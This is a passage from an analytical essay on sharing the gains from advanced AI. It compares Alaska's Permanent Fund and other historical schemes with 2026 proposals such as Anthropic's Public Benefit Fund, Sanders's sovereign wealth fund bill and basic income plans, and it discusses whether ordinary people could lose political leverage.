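Alaska's plan had an advantage over the others because the state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where oil companies made a huge discovery in 1968. The companies therefore had to pay the state for the oil they took. In 1969 the state earned $900 million from selling drilling rights, and it soon spent the money. Many Alaskans wanted to save some of the next windfall.

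In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's investment earnings, but the principal may only be invested unless voters approve another amendment. The constitution does not mention a dividend to residents, which depends on ordinary laws.

Governor Jay Hammond wanted Alaska's Permanent Fund to pay dividends partly because he thought people who received a payment each year would defend the fund against politicians. The state paid the first dividend, $1,000, in 1982. Hammond's reasoning held up for a long time. In 1999 the state government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 per cent said no. The fund kept growing and was worth $91.9 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund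 sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

The dividend itself was easier to cut. A legal formula tied it to the fund's recent earnings, but oil revenue fell sharply after 2014, and Alaska had no state income or sales tax to make up the loss. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payments. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Politicians now set the amount, often at the end of budget negotiations, Fortune (2025) reports.

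In 2021 Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a Permanent Fund dividend of $2,350, but negotiators agreed on $1,100 (Alaska Public Media, 2021). Residents received $1,702 in 2024, including $298 to help with energy costs (Juneau Empire, *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*), and $1,000 in 2025.

The bargaining over Alaska's 2026 dividend was typical. In April the state House voted 21 to 19 to pass a budget with a $1,500 dividend (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers then cut it to $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs. KSTK (2026) attributes the extra $200 to higher oil revenues during the war between the United States and Iran. Nearly 600,000 people qualified (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Prices had more than tripled since the first $1,000 dividend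 in 1982, so this one bought less than a third as much.

Keithley (2026) calculates in *The Friday column* that each person would have received about $3,900 under the old formula. He campaigns against the cuts and calls them a tax. He cites an economist at the University of Alaska who considers this the most regressive tax ever proposed. A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. The cuts do this, since the missing $2,700 is 9 per cent of an income of $30,000 but less than 1 per cent of an income of $300,000.

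Legislators reasonably reply that the same money pays for public services. The fund sent $3.8 billion to the state in its last financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue legislators could spend freely. Dividends of $3,900 for 600,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion, leaving much less for schools and healthcare, which poorer families also need. An income tax could pay for both dividends and services, but it would fall mainly on higher earners, who could use their votes to oppose it.

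The dividend's popularity has therefore protected it from abolition much better than from cuts. Voters who want a larger payment often also want good schools and no income tax, and legislators can avoid choosing openly between those two by trimming the dividend.

The constitution also leaves the fund exposed to inflation. It stops the legislature from spending the principal but does not require anyone to increase it as prices rise, so its buying power can shrink. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the last financial year, but for the second year running the state moved no earnings into the principal to offset inflation (Alaska News, *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*, 2026).

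Oil was also a much easier source of public income than automation. Alaska owned the oil before anyone pumped it, and officials could count the barrels. When a company replaces clerks with software, the gains may go to its shareholders, the software's developers, or customers through lower prices, and much of the money may leave the state. Because the public doesn't already own these gains, a government would have to tax them or acquire shares in the companies, a problem that designers of AI wealth funds also face.

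### The conditions for lasting distribution

Four conditions recur in these cases: legal authority to act, an identifiable source of money, organised beneficiaries, and something those beneficiaries could withhold.

| | Alberta's dividend | Family Assistance Plan | Dock agreement | Alaska's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Federal government controlled banking | Congress had it | A contract, until 1966 | Constitution for the fund, ordinary law for the dividend |
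| Source of money | New credit | General taxation | Employers' payments out of their savings | Oil royalties and investment returns |
| Organised beneficiaries | Study groups and a party | Hardly any among the working poor | A union | Most of the electorate |
| Something to withhold | Votes in one province | Very little | Labour | Votes |
| Result | Never paid | Never passed | Paid to existing members | Paid every year, but cut |

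Entering politics was not enough to get these plans carried out. Aberhart had the best-organised supporters of any of them, and they gave him nearly every seat in Alberta's legislature, but they could not vote out a federal government that the rest of Canada had chosen. Congress could have paid for Nixon's plan with ordinary taxes, but few senators had reason to fear the families who would have gained from it.

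Four cases are too few to prove that a plan needs all of these conditions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Alaskans do not go on strike for their dividend, but almost all of them receive it, so a politician who attacked it would find few voters with nothing to lose. The dockworkers had no special law to protect their fund, but employers kept paying because a strike would have cost them more.

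Organisation also affected who got left out. The ILWU bargained for its existing members and had little reason to share a limited fund with casual workers. Alaska's payment goes to children and newcomers as well as long-standing residents, partly because the US Supreme Court stopped the state from paying more to people who had lived there longer. A broad payment is harder for a small group to capture, but even a modest increase is expensive. Another $100 for each Alaskan costs about $60 million.

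Timing matters most for people whose only leverage is their work. The dockworkers sold their work rules while employers still needed large gangs to load ships by hand. If they had waited until containers replaced most of that work, employers would have had much less reason to pay. Automation doesn't weaken votes in the same way, which is why Leontief asked about horses that could vote. But Alaskans have kept their votes and still receive less than a third of what they would have received under the old dividend formula.

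## How would current proposals distribute the gains from advanced AI?

The main proposals of late 2026 would keep money, companies and elections. They differ over whether people should receive cash or own part of the machines. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, expects the government to send everyone generous cheques. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, would tax AI companies or capital gains to support people whose work loses its value. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, no longer thinks cash alone is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to put half of each large AI company into a public fund. Anthropic has set aside 5 per cent of its shares for public benefit.

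### Who would control the capital?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) discusses a future in which AI and robots could take over many people's jobs. It arranges schemes for distributing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens over income-producing assets. Current proposals fit this scale roughly as follows, from least control to most.

| Type of scheme | Who controls the capital | Current proposal |
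|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Its private owners | Anthropic's fund |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom an elected government taxes | Musk's cheques, Amodei's income support |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Sanders's bill |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Investment accounts |

If an AI company moves from California to Singapore, a government that relies on taxing it to pay for a basic income may lose much of the money. A sovereign wealth fund that owned shares in the company would keep them and collect any dividends, as would citizens who held shares themselves. Those citizens could also vote at the company's meetings without going through the state.

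The order is approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund with a large stake might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could, especially if the small shareholders had no votes. Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, are also hard to place on the scale. Norway's wealth fund already helps pay for public services, while Alaska's also pays residents a dividend.

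### What a steady wage total hides

How much help people would need depends on what AI does to their pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year.

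If national income without AI would have been 100, the extreme scenario gives these results:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 132.4 |
| Labour share | 60% | 45.2% |
| Total pay | 60 | 59.8 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 72.6 |

Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, because their smaller share of a larger economy comes to the same amount. Owners receive nearly all of the gain, and The State of AI puts the rise in their income at 81.4 per cent.

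The total is steady, but workers fare very differently. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals and office staff, is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 per cent higher. An accountant who would have earned $80,000 gets $70,800, and an electrician who would have earned $60,000 gets $80,400. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is also unemployed.

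The accountant would probably fare even worse in reality than in the model. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. A real accountant would have to train first, and might be 55 with a mortgage. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so its electricians face no competition from machines before 2030.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok welcomes the result for total pay, because it means a falling labour share need not make workers poorer overall. He reports that restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 per cent of GDP. That is about 12 units in the table, or a little over a third of what the owners gain. The figure probably overstates what workers from those occupations have lost, because some will have moved to other paid work.

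Korinek and colleagues argue that no government has ever paid compensation on this scale for technological change. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic, because retiring accountants don't need to retrain and young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, though he accepts that this would make little difference by 2030. He also suggests moving taxes from wages to spending. If workers do 45 per cent of the country's spending, each dollar of tax moved saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in spending tax, leaving them 55 cents better off. But much of that relief would go to the electricians, who have already had a large pay rise, and none would go to people without a wage.

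Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario could also cost more than either of Tabarrok's precedents, and could continue for years. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-time payments to slave owners after abolition came to roughly 5 per cent.

Most Americans expect milder effects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults and put the median answers into the model. In the resulting projection, GDP is about 8 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and cognitive employment is about 4 per cent lower.

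### Anthropic's 5 per cent

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

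Eight days later, the company's registration statement for its stock market listing described the shares as already contributed. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, found no mention in the statement of a stockholder vote on the contribution and could not confirm that one had taken place.

The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Until the board approves a governance structure, it decides what the fund gives away and to whom. The fund holds 846,840,960 Class N shares, which, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carry no votes except where the law requires them. So far Anthropic has moved shares within the company, and the public will gain only when the fund distributes something.

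Anthropic also says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from older commitments, including the co-founders' pledge to donate 80 per cent of their holdings and a programme that matches employees' donations.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives the company's value at the debut as $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly put it above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Anthropic has not promised everyone a dividend, but if the fund held a 5 per cent stake and distributed 5 per cent of its value each year among about 342 million US residents, each could receive about $11 a year at the $1.5 trillion valuation.

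| | Company worth $1.5 trillion | Company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly payment | $3.75 billion | $5 billion |
| For each resident | About $11 | About $15 |

These figures are slightly too high, because Anthropic issued over 1.4 billion new shares in the offering and a private sale alongside it, which reduced the fund's percentage.

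The extra contributions would help only modestly. The first becomes possible once the shares trade above $124.50 on at least 90 out of 120 trading days. After three such steps, the share price would be about $280 and the company would be worth around $5 trillion. If the board had made every contribution by then, the fund could hold roughly 11 per cent of the company and pay each resident about $80 a year. Even paying out 5 per cent of the whole company's current value would give each person less than $300.

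The money would do much more good if the fund concentrated on people who had lost their jobs. With $3.75 billion a year, it could give 250,000 of them $15,000 each. This would be valuable help, but the board would have to choose who received it.

### Cash for everyone

Musk makes the largest promise. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him predicting that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that there will be "universal high income" and no need to save. He has also called for the federal government to send the cheques. The quoted statements don't specify an amount or a tax to fund the payments.

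A government payment to every adult could become large without the government taking a larger share of the economy. If the government gives each adult $12,000 a year and the economy grows tenfold while the population stays the same, the same share of GDP would pay each adult $120,000. But that depends on the economy growing that much and on the government still being able to tax the growth.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He says the government could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The United States generally taxes capital gains when owners sell, so a founder who kept his shares might pay little capital gains tax for decades. A tax on company profits would raise money sooner if the companies were profitable.

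Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a separate summary of the company's policy proposals, ties its recommendations for the US government to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5 per cent, the government would widen access to investment accounts, fund training and insure workers against having to take a lower-paid job.
- At about 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add support for particular industries and basic needs.
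- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing ownership.

Anthropic says it is willing to help fund these measures and has committed $200 million to research on them and $150 million to a fellowship programme. It says it is less sure about the last group.

The unemployment rate could miss much of the damage in Anthropic's extreme scenario. An accountant whose pay is $9,200 lower still has a job, so he isn't counted as unemployed. Anthropic recognises this and wants governments to watch wages and the labour share too. A law that triggered payments automatically would have to specify how far wages and the labour share must fall before payments begin.

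In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi estimates how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for a basic income with no new taxes. He assumes the worst case, in which no new kinds of job appear. Each American adult would receive $12,000 a year, at a total cost of about 11 per cent of GDP. He concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. It would reach that level by about 2028 if its capability doubled every year from 2025, or around 2052 if doubling took ten years.

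But his headline result cannot be right, because it requires owners to receive more than the entire national income. Nayebi assumes that the government collects about 14.5 per cent of the income from capital, and that running the AI systems uses up half of that. The budget then has to satisfy:

11% of GDP = 14.5% × 50% × capital share

The capital share would have to be about 152 per cent. In Nayebi's formula, it can rise with AI's productivity and isn't capped at 100 per cent.

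His other main result is that AI needs to be only about three times as productive as existing automation if the public's share rises to a third. The capital share would then have to be 66 per cent, which is at least possible. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the capital share is about 55 per cent, so the government would have to collect 40 per cent of all income from capital, or 20 per cent if none of the money went on costs. A basic income of this size therefore looks affordable in a very rich economy, but probably not at today's tax rates.

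Nayebi also finds that a monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund, because it earns larger profits for the government to tax. But people wouldn't necessarily be better off with a monopoly. Competition reduces those profits partly by lowering prices, which benefits customers whether or not the government pays them a basic income.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

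The companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the fund. An investor with 10 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10 per cent of the company to 5. If the company later issued four shares to its staff, it would have to issue four more to the fund to keep the fund's stake at half.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI businesses, which include data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as the largest AI models. That would cover many more companies than the handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" Sanders complains about. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from the AI part.

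Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years.

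The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need some support from other shareholders to pass one. It would pursue goals such as worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment, even when these conflicted with profit. For instance, it might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, though this might lower the share price.

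Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each resident. That is about 70 to 90 times what Anthropic's stake could pay, but only a twelfth of Nayebi's basic income for adults. The payment would also rise and fall with the stock market. If AI shares lost half their value and did not recover, it would fall to about $500. The office says that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses, but residents would bear them too, through smaller payments.

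The bill doesn't fully explain where the cash would come from. The payments may not require the fund to sell its shares, but growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none. The commission could press them to pay more, which would leave less for research and new data centres, or it could choose to sell some shares and give up part of its control. Congress would also have to approve the spending, and could put the money towards healthcare, education or housing instead of cheques.

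The bill overstates the agreement when it names OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. Musk's quoted proposal is for cheques and does not mention a fund. Anthropic first surveyed nine categories of policy ideas and said it did not know which policies would turn out best. Its later framework mentions wealth funds only as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment.

President Donald Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), the White House had not specified how large the stakes would be or what it would do with them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports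 that Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers such "pre-distribution" to giving away cash.

### Shares or computing power of one's own

Universal basic capital would give people the assets themselves. Sanders's $7 trillion, divided equally, would be about $20,500 for each resident. At 5 per cent a year, that would produce the same payment of roughly $1,000. But each person could vote their own shares, and could sell them unless the law prevented it. Someone who sold everything to pay off a debt would have no dividend the following year, whereas nobody can sell their part of a public fund.

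People could also buy shares with a basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for it to do so. Many people may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including those who would not have bought shares, from a few very rich people gaining too much influence. And the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply than millions of small owners could. The last reason supports a public fund at least as much as individual accounts.

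Amodei and his company, Anthropic, both include capital accounts in their proposals. Anthropic wants to open the existing accounts to more people and more kinds of investment, objecting that they can hold only index funds and "not a stake in AI companies". An American index fund usually owns some shares in listed technology companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but it cannot invest in a private AI company until that company goes public.

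Accounts for children would build up slowly, and an accountant who loses his job in 2029 cannot live on his daughter's investments. Accounts for adults could help him sooner, but an account would need $240,000 to provide $12,000 a year at a 5 per cent return.

Altman's recent ideas fall between a public fund and individual ownership. According to Knight, he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He suggested public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. OpenAI has likewise proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no investments.

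A share of computing power might be more useful than cash to someone starting a business. Others would want to sell their share, so its value to them would depend on the market price. If everyone received a fixed number of chip hours and computing became ten times cheaper, each allowance would sell for a tenth as much. A fixed percentage of the country's total capacity would hold its value better as that capacity grew, but someone who needed to pay the rent would still have to find a buyer.

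## Do the AI proposals repeat the old mistakes?

Most of the AI proposals avoid the post-scarcity movements' biggest mistake, expecting politics to disappear. Sanders, Amodei and Altman all want the public's share to come through taxes or shareholdings, which leaves legislators to argue about the terms. But the proposals repeat some of the other mistakes. Musk promises plenty without saying who will pay for it, Anthropic saves its largest measures for an emergency, and none of the plans has organised supporters to match the dockworkers' union or the Townsend clubs.

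| Proposal | Assumes abundance will spread | Waits for a crisis | Unclear who decides | Lacks organised defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's cheques | Largely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy plan | No | Partly | No, Congress would | Yes |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No | No | The company's board, for now | Yes |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders's bill | No | No | No | Popular, but not organised |
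| Investment accounts | No | No | No | Until the accounts are worth defending |

### Who pays for the cheques?

Musk's forecast that nobody will need to save is the closest thing in the current debate to Scott's promises. Relying on it is risky, because someone who doesn't save will own nothing when wages fall and will depend entirely on the government's cheque.

Economic growth makes such a cheque possible, but a government still has to send it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, those whose skills AI makes more valuable and those whom AI can replace. Suppose each group earns 50 before AI, and afterwards the first earns 75 and the second 40. If the government moves 15 from the first group to the second, they end up with 60 and 55, and both are better off than before. If it does nothing, the second group is poorer than before, even though the country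 is richer. The taxpayers in this example are other workers, such as the electricians in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and they may not feel they owe the accountants anything.

Even a payment that starts out generous can fall behind economic growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) accepts that some form of UBI may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work, and suggests tying it to national output or total capital. If the economy grew tenfold and Nayebi's $12,000 payment stayed the same, the cost would fall from about 11 per cent of GDP to about 1 per cent, and nearly all the growth would go to others. Politicians could still abandon the formula, as they did with Alaska's dividend.

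Altman's "universal basic compute" looks a little like the energy certificate, because everybody would receive an equal claim on something physical. But people could sell their computing time for money, which Scott would have forbidden. Someone who badly wanted a flat by the lake could sell some of that time and bid for the flat.

### Waiting for the emergency

Anthropic would save its largest measures until unemployment reached unprecedented levels. This plan is much better than Technocracy's plan to wait for a collapse, because Anthropic also lists smaller measures for earlier stages. Waiting also makes sense because it avoids raising taxes for a disaster that may never come.

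Workers would be asking for the most help when employers needed them least. The dockworkers avoided this problem by bargaining early. Congress could also act early by passing a law now that starts payments automatically if wages or labour's share of income fall far enough. A later Congress could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly.

Voters are already worried enough to make this worth trying. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* found that 71 per cent of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs.

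### Naming the people in charge

Fresco's organisation said that no one would make the decisions, whereas Sanders's bill would have a seven-member commission make them. Newsday reports that the commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans.

Naming the commissioners lets people argue about whether they should have the job. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns about concentrated power, as the senator does, but rejects his solution. One danger is that the government would profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate. A safety rule that delayed a new model by six months could reduce everyone's dividend, and voters might notice the smaller dividend more than the avoided risk.

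OpenAI's plan leaves more undecided. Companies would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which could pay citizens directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to put them in a government-affiliated body. Until that body is chosen, there is no way to know who would vote the shares or decide the payments.

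### Popular, but who would fight for it?

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults about whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question attributed the idea to an unnamed senator, support was 69 per cent overall and 59 per cent among Republicans. Among other respondents, whose question named Sanders, it was 64 per cent overall and 48 per cent among Republicans.

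Stanciuc (2026) used the higher figure in the headline of *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. But the detailed results in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) show that only 21 per cent strongly supported the unnamed senator's proposal. Respondents also could not say they were unsure. When the same survey offered that option in a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35 per cent chose it. Many of the 69 per cent had probably never thought about the idea.

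A much larger survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), measured support for policies after respondents had read short arguments for and against them. Of the 79 policies, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Help for workers, such as retraining, was more popular than taxes or public ownership. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, warns that the popular measures may not be big enough for the problem.

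Americans also seem to prefer owning the machines to living on an allowance. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that a plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of AI systems and robots, and that people preferred a jobs guarantee to a UBI. Guaranteed jobs would give people an income and something to do, but they would not restore much bargaining power, because a strike by people whose work the economy does not need would be easy to ignore.

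Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither the Republicans nor the Democrats on AI policy. This leaves room for an unusual alliance, and Trump and Sanders have both proposed public stakes in AI companies. But their camps have not agreed on the purpose of those stakes, and disagreement over the details helped to defeat Nixon's Family Assistance Plan.

More people would defend Sanders's fund once payments began, as happened with Alaska's, because every resident would lose money if Congress closed it. Getting the first payment through Congress is harder. People might never defend Anthropic's fund in the same way, since it would help only selected recipients and nobody would have a right to the money.

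### When the builders offer a share

Scott expected to take industry away from its owners, whereas some of today's owners are offering part of it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had heard the idea of a public wealth fund well before Sanders announced his bill, and that OpenAI had published a formal proposal in April. It also reports that when Altman met Sanders in June, he said he wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50 per cent stake.

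This support helps because a company that has proposed public ownership cannot easily claim later that public ownership would ruin it. Donated shares could also reach the public sooner than a compulsory transfer, which the companies would surely challenge in court. The public would also gain more from a donated 5 per cent of a company than from a bill for half of it that failed to pass.

However, a donor decides how much to give. At the $850 billion valuation Fortune reported for OpenAI in June, each 1 per cent of the company would be worth $8.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, every US resident would get about $1.24 a year. The donor can also give non-voting shares, as Anthropic did for its own fund, and then cite the gift as a reason not to pass a law.

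In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought that AI companies' proposals for regulating their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Fortune reports that Sanders called his talk with Altman a good discussion but said that the interests of AI companies and ordinary Americans were fundamentally not aligned.

Altman and Amodei may be entirely sincere, but the dockworkers didn't have to rely on their employers' sincerity. The employers paid into the workers' fund because the union could stop the ships. AI companies face no comparable strike, so a credible threat of legislation is probably the best substitute. Roosevelt proposed higher taxes on the rich partly because Huey Long was demanding much more, and Sanders's bill could similarly push the companies to offer more, even if it never passes.

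### What if nobody needs our work?

A threat of legislation works only while voters have power over the government. Several writers think AI could eventually weaken that too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and employers have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. People could refuse to do these things, so those in power had reason to give them votes, schools and welfare.
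3. AI and robots may do the work, produce the taxable profits, and staff the offices and the army.
4. People would then keep their votes and payments only if the owners of the machines and the leaders of the state went on choosing to respect them.

Trammell and Ho add that industrial work made workers easier to organise, because it brought them together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them literate. Unemployed people living on transfers would have no shared workplace to walk out of.

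*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes between the control people exercise deliberately, through votes and purchases, and the influence they have because institutions cannot run without them. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, but he may not have to if the soldiers are machines. The paper also argues that these losses of influence would reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing the law.

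A basic income would not necessarily prevent this. In one of their scenarios, people remain prosperous, perhaps through government payments, but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

Oil already lets several governments do without their citizens' taxes, so there is some evidence about how such governments behave. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman built public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the rate fell only from 263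 to 109.

A ruler who does not need his people's taxes may still look after them, as Oman's did. But Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's shared their oil money because they feared revolt. If they are right, Oman supports the bargaining-power argument more than it contradicts it, because its people could still threaten their ruler. Norway is a more reassuring example, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the revenue.

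The AI proposals also share a problem with the oil states. Amodei's taxes and Sanders's fund would both pay for public benefits out of AI profits, so the government would depend less on what ordinary people earn. Governments need not refuse the money, but they have good reason to strengthen courts, elections and individual rights to the payments before it becomes most of the budget.

The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, bankruptcies or political bans that slow the spread of AI, and people would then keep some of their leverage. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, an electricians' strike in 2030 would be a serious matter.

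### The old and the disabled

Trammell and Ho reply to the gloomier version of this argument by pointing out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Such payments would not inevitably stop if more people needed them.

The reply is strongest for people with severe disabilities, many of whom have never been able to strike and are too few to decide an election. The United States has guaranteed a minimum income to poor disabled people since the 1972 law that followed the defeat of Nixon's plan. It is hard to explain by bargaining power alone why that programme has lasted more than fifty years.

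Supplemental Security Income is not generous, however. In 2025 it paid a single person at most $967 a month, about three-quarters of the official poverty guideline and roughly half of what the average retired worker received from Social Security. Retired workers have paid contributions throughout their careers, they vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to join them one day. The difference suggests that goodwill can sustain a payment, but that people with more political influence get a larger one.

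Pensions also come from governments that still need workers. A government that stopped paying them would anger the pensioners' children, who pay taxes and staff the hospitals. No democracy has yet existed in which the children's work was unnecessary too. In such a democracy, though, the great majority of voters would live on transfers, so no party could win a fair election by promising to abolish the payments. Their survival would depend on elections continuing.

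Trammell and Ho also consider a replacement for the strike, in which each citizen would own some productive equipment and could switch it off. They admit that this may sound cartoonish, and use it mainly to show what secure control would involve. A person who could shut down part of a power station would have bargaining power, but could also use it for blackmail, and the neighbours would need electricity whatever the dispute was about. Voting shares are much safer, though they work only while courts enforce shareholders' rights.

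### Would the machines end up with a few families?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine what happens to ownership if machines can do all the work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth naturally concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was mostly wrong about the past, because as owners accumulated capital, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. A workshop with two workers, for example, gets little from a third hammer.

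Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this correction. Owners could keep adding machines without running out of workers, and the capital share would rise towards 100 per cent. Income would be distributed at least as unequally as capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

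The gap could also keep widening. Suppose one family has $10 million that grows by 10 per cent a year, and another has $1 million that grows by 8 per cent. If neither spends anything, the first family goes from being 10 times as rich as the second to 25 times as rich after fifty years. The rich could plausibly earn higher returns because some of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

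They still think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, since the government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They recommend a steep tax on capital that would take more from larger fortunes.

The main obstacle is that capital can move. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 per cent, which a fully automated economy might allow, this would take less than a year. Sanders's fund could keep its shares in a company that moved abroad, but would have no claim on a new competitor that started there.

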